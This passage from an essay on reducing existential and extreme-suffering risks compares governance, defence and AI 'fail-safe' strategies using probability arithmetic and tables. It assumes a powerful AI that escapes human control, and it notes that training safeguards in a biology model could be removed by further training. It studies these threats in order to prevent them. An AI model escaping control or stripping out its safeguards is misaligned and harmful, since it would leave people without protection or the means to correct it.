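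Independent settlements make human extinction less likely, so someone who wants to secure an acceptable future would usually welcome them. So would an optimiser who thinks that each flourishing settlement adds value. Someone who fears the worst futures has to consider that each new settlement is another place where something terrible could happen, so the expected number of terrible outcomes rises as settlements multiply. If each settlement has a 1% chance of becoming a permanent hell, the chance that at least one does is about 3% with three settlements and 11% with 12.

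### Spreading power

Similar arithmetic applies to governments. Suppose a world government has a 20% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If ten independent countries each have the same chance, the chance that all ten become tyrannies is about one in ten million. The true chance would be much higher because tyrannies can spread by conquest and imitation, but at least one country would often remain free.

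In this example, the expected share of humanity living under tyranny is 20% whether there is one world government or ten countries with equal populations. A world government creates a 20% chance that everyone is oppressed, while ten countries create an 89% chance that at least some people are. Someone who cares only about total suffering has no reason to prefer either, unless free countries would shelter refugees or help to bring the tyrannies down. A risk-averse person prefers ten countries, as does anyone who mainly wants humanity to remain able to correct its mistakes.

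The odds are worse when one country can destroy everybody. If each of the ten countries has a 1% chance of releasing a deadly plague, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. Bostrom similarly argues that when many people can each publish a dangerous discovery on their own, and they disagree about whether that is wise, the chance that somebody publishes it approaches certainty as their number grows. This is the main reason to consider global governance despite the danger of tyranny.

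Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, suggests making this choice less stark by making the surrounding world safer. People deal with fire through safer materials, smoke detectors, building codes and fire services, rather than by designing matches that can't burn down a house. The United States was spending over $300 billion a year on these measures by 2014. People could likewise protect buildings against airborne disease, or develop wearable devices that detect a threat and help the immune system respond.

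Nielsen doubts that safeguards built into AI models will be enough, because any deep understanding of nature can serve good and bad ends. For example, the makers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on the genomes of many organisms, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex life from its training data. Nielsen thinks people could easily undo this by training the model further. Other developers may leave out the safeguards, and some will have commercial or military reasons to do so.

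If better defences reduced each country's chance of causing a global catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of the ten did so would fall from 9.6% to 1%, without a world government having to control them. But the comparison with fire is limited, because most fires destroy only a building or a district and cities have learned from thousands of them, while humanity might not survive its first engineered plague. Bostrom also warns that some weapons may have no adequate defence.

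Companies supply plenty of safety when customers would notice if it were missing. Nielsen reports that airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. But companies have less reason to prevent harms that appear slowly or fall on other people, such as those from asbestos and air pollution. Defences against engineered diseases protect many people who haven't paid for them, so governments would probably have to fund much of the work.

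Even a world with good defences would need some surveillance. Nielsen wants the technology to limit what the watchers can learn, so that nobody has to trust them. For instance, a company could screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences while the orders remain encrypted, and inspectors could check a nuclear warhead without learning how it works. Nielsen says people don't yet know how to make surveillance as a whole work this way. A cautious civilisation would therefore test such systems on a small scale before relying on them.

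People who fear extreme suffering have reasons both for and against spreading power more widely. It would limit the harm any one cruel ruler could do, one of DiGiovanni's worries, but leave more rivals who could threaten to create victims. Strong military defences can also protect a cruel regime from those who would free its victims, a drawback that clean air and better vaccines don't have. An optimiser would add that free societies can learn from one another, though power that nobody can dislodge might keep a large share of the universe in the hands of people who use it badly.

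### AI that fails without creating suffering

If no defence can stop a powerful AI that escapes human control, it still matters whether the AI leaves an empty universe or fills it with minds in torment. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-Focused AI Safety*, recommends a "fail-safe" approach, which means identifying the outcomes people least want and avoiding them. He thinks this may be much easier than getting everything right.

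The case for depessimisation depends on how bad the terrible outcomes are and how much easier it is to avoid them than to achieve a great one. Suppose a great future is worth 100, an empty one 0 and a terrible one −20. Moving one percentage point of probability from an empty future to a great one is worth five times as much as moving one from a terrible future to an empty one. But if researchers with the same budget could move either ten points from terrible to empty or one from empty to great, fail-safe work would do twice as much good. This advantage would end once they had eliminated the terrible outcomes, so the value of the work also depends on how likely those outcomes were to begin with.

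Some efforts to make AI succeed could make its failures worse, because goals that are almost right may be more dangerous than goals that have nothing to do with people. The table shows a project before and after an improvement of this kind.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a great future (100) | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of an empty future (0) | 49% | 37% |
| Chance of a terrible future | 1% | 3% |
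| Expected value if the terrible future is worth −100 | 49 | 57 |
| Expected value if the terrible future is worth −600 | 44 | 42 |

Someone who wants the highest chance of an acceptable future would make the improvement however bad the terrible future was. An optimiser would make it only if the terrible future had a value above −500. Someone who gives priority to avoiding the worst futures would probably refuse, or ask the researchers to add a fail-safe first.

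Nobody has a reason to oppose a fail-safe that uses no resources and never goes wrong, but the aim of securing an acceptable future gives no reason to spend resources on one either. A fail-safe that triggers by mistake could be disastrous. Suppose a great future is worth 100 points, an empty one 0 and a terrible one −100. If a great future has a 60% chance and a false alarm would empty one in 50 of those futures, the expected loss is 1.2 points. Removing a 3% chance of a terrible future would gain 3 points, so an optimiser would still accept the fail-safe. Someone who wants the highest chance of an acceptable future would refuse it, because false alarms lower that chance. A fail-safe that switched the AI off while people were still alive would be far better on all four aims, but nobody can count on that once an AI has escaped control.

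A fail-safe also needs a definition of suffering, which may be as imperfect as any other goal. A cautious person therefore has a reason to use several simple safeguards instead of asking one AI to minimise suffering. Nielsen's doubt about built-in safeguards also applies, because a fail-safe protects people only from developers who install it. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) considers superintelligence as a possible remedy for extreme suffering as well as a source of it. Stopping an AI could therefore remove a way to help victims elsewhere.

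### The strategies compared

In the table below, "agree" means that none of the four aims gives a strong reason to oppose a strategy that works as intended, and "conflict" means that at least one does.

| Strategy | Acceptable future | Worst futures first | Caution | Great future | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted checks on dangerous materials and laboratories | For | For | For | For | Agree |
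| Universal surveillance under a world government | For, if it prevents more extinction than it adds tyranny | Usually against | Against, because it is hard to undo | Against, unless the threat is severe | Conflict |
| A temporary delay that rivals also observe | For | For | For | For, if it ends | Agree |
| A permanent ban on a powerful technology | For, if a modest future is acceptable | For, if the technology could cause extreme suffering | Divided, because it prevents later correction | Usually against | Conflict |
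| Prevention of catastrophes and early response | For | For | For | For | Agree |
| Shelters and independent settlements | For | Against, if survivors or settlers may be cruel | For | For | Conflict |
| Protection against disease for everyone | For | For | For | For | Agree |
| Many powers that nobody can conquer | For, if none can destroy the rest | Divided, because victims may be beyond help | For, if their mistakes stay local | Divided, because bad uses of resources may last | Conflict |
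| AI that fails without creating suffering, at no cost to success | Indifferent | For | For | For | Agree |
| The same safeguard, at some cost to success | Against | For | For, if false alarms are rare | For, if terrible futures are bad or likely enough | Conflict |
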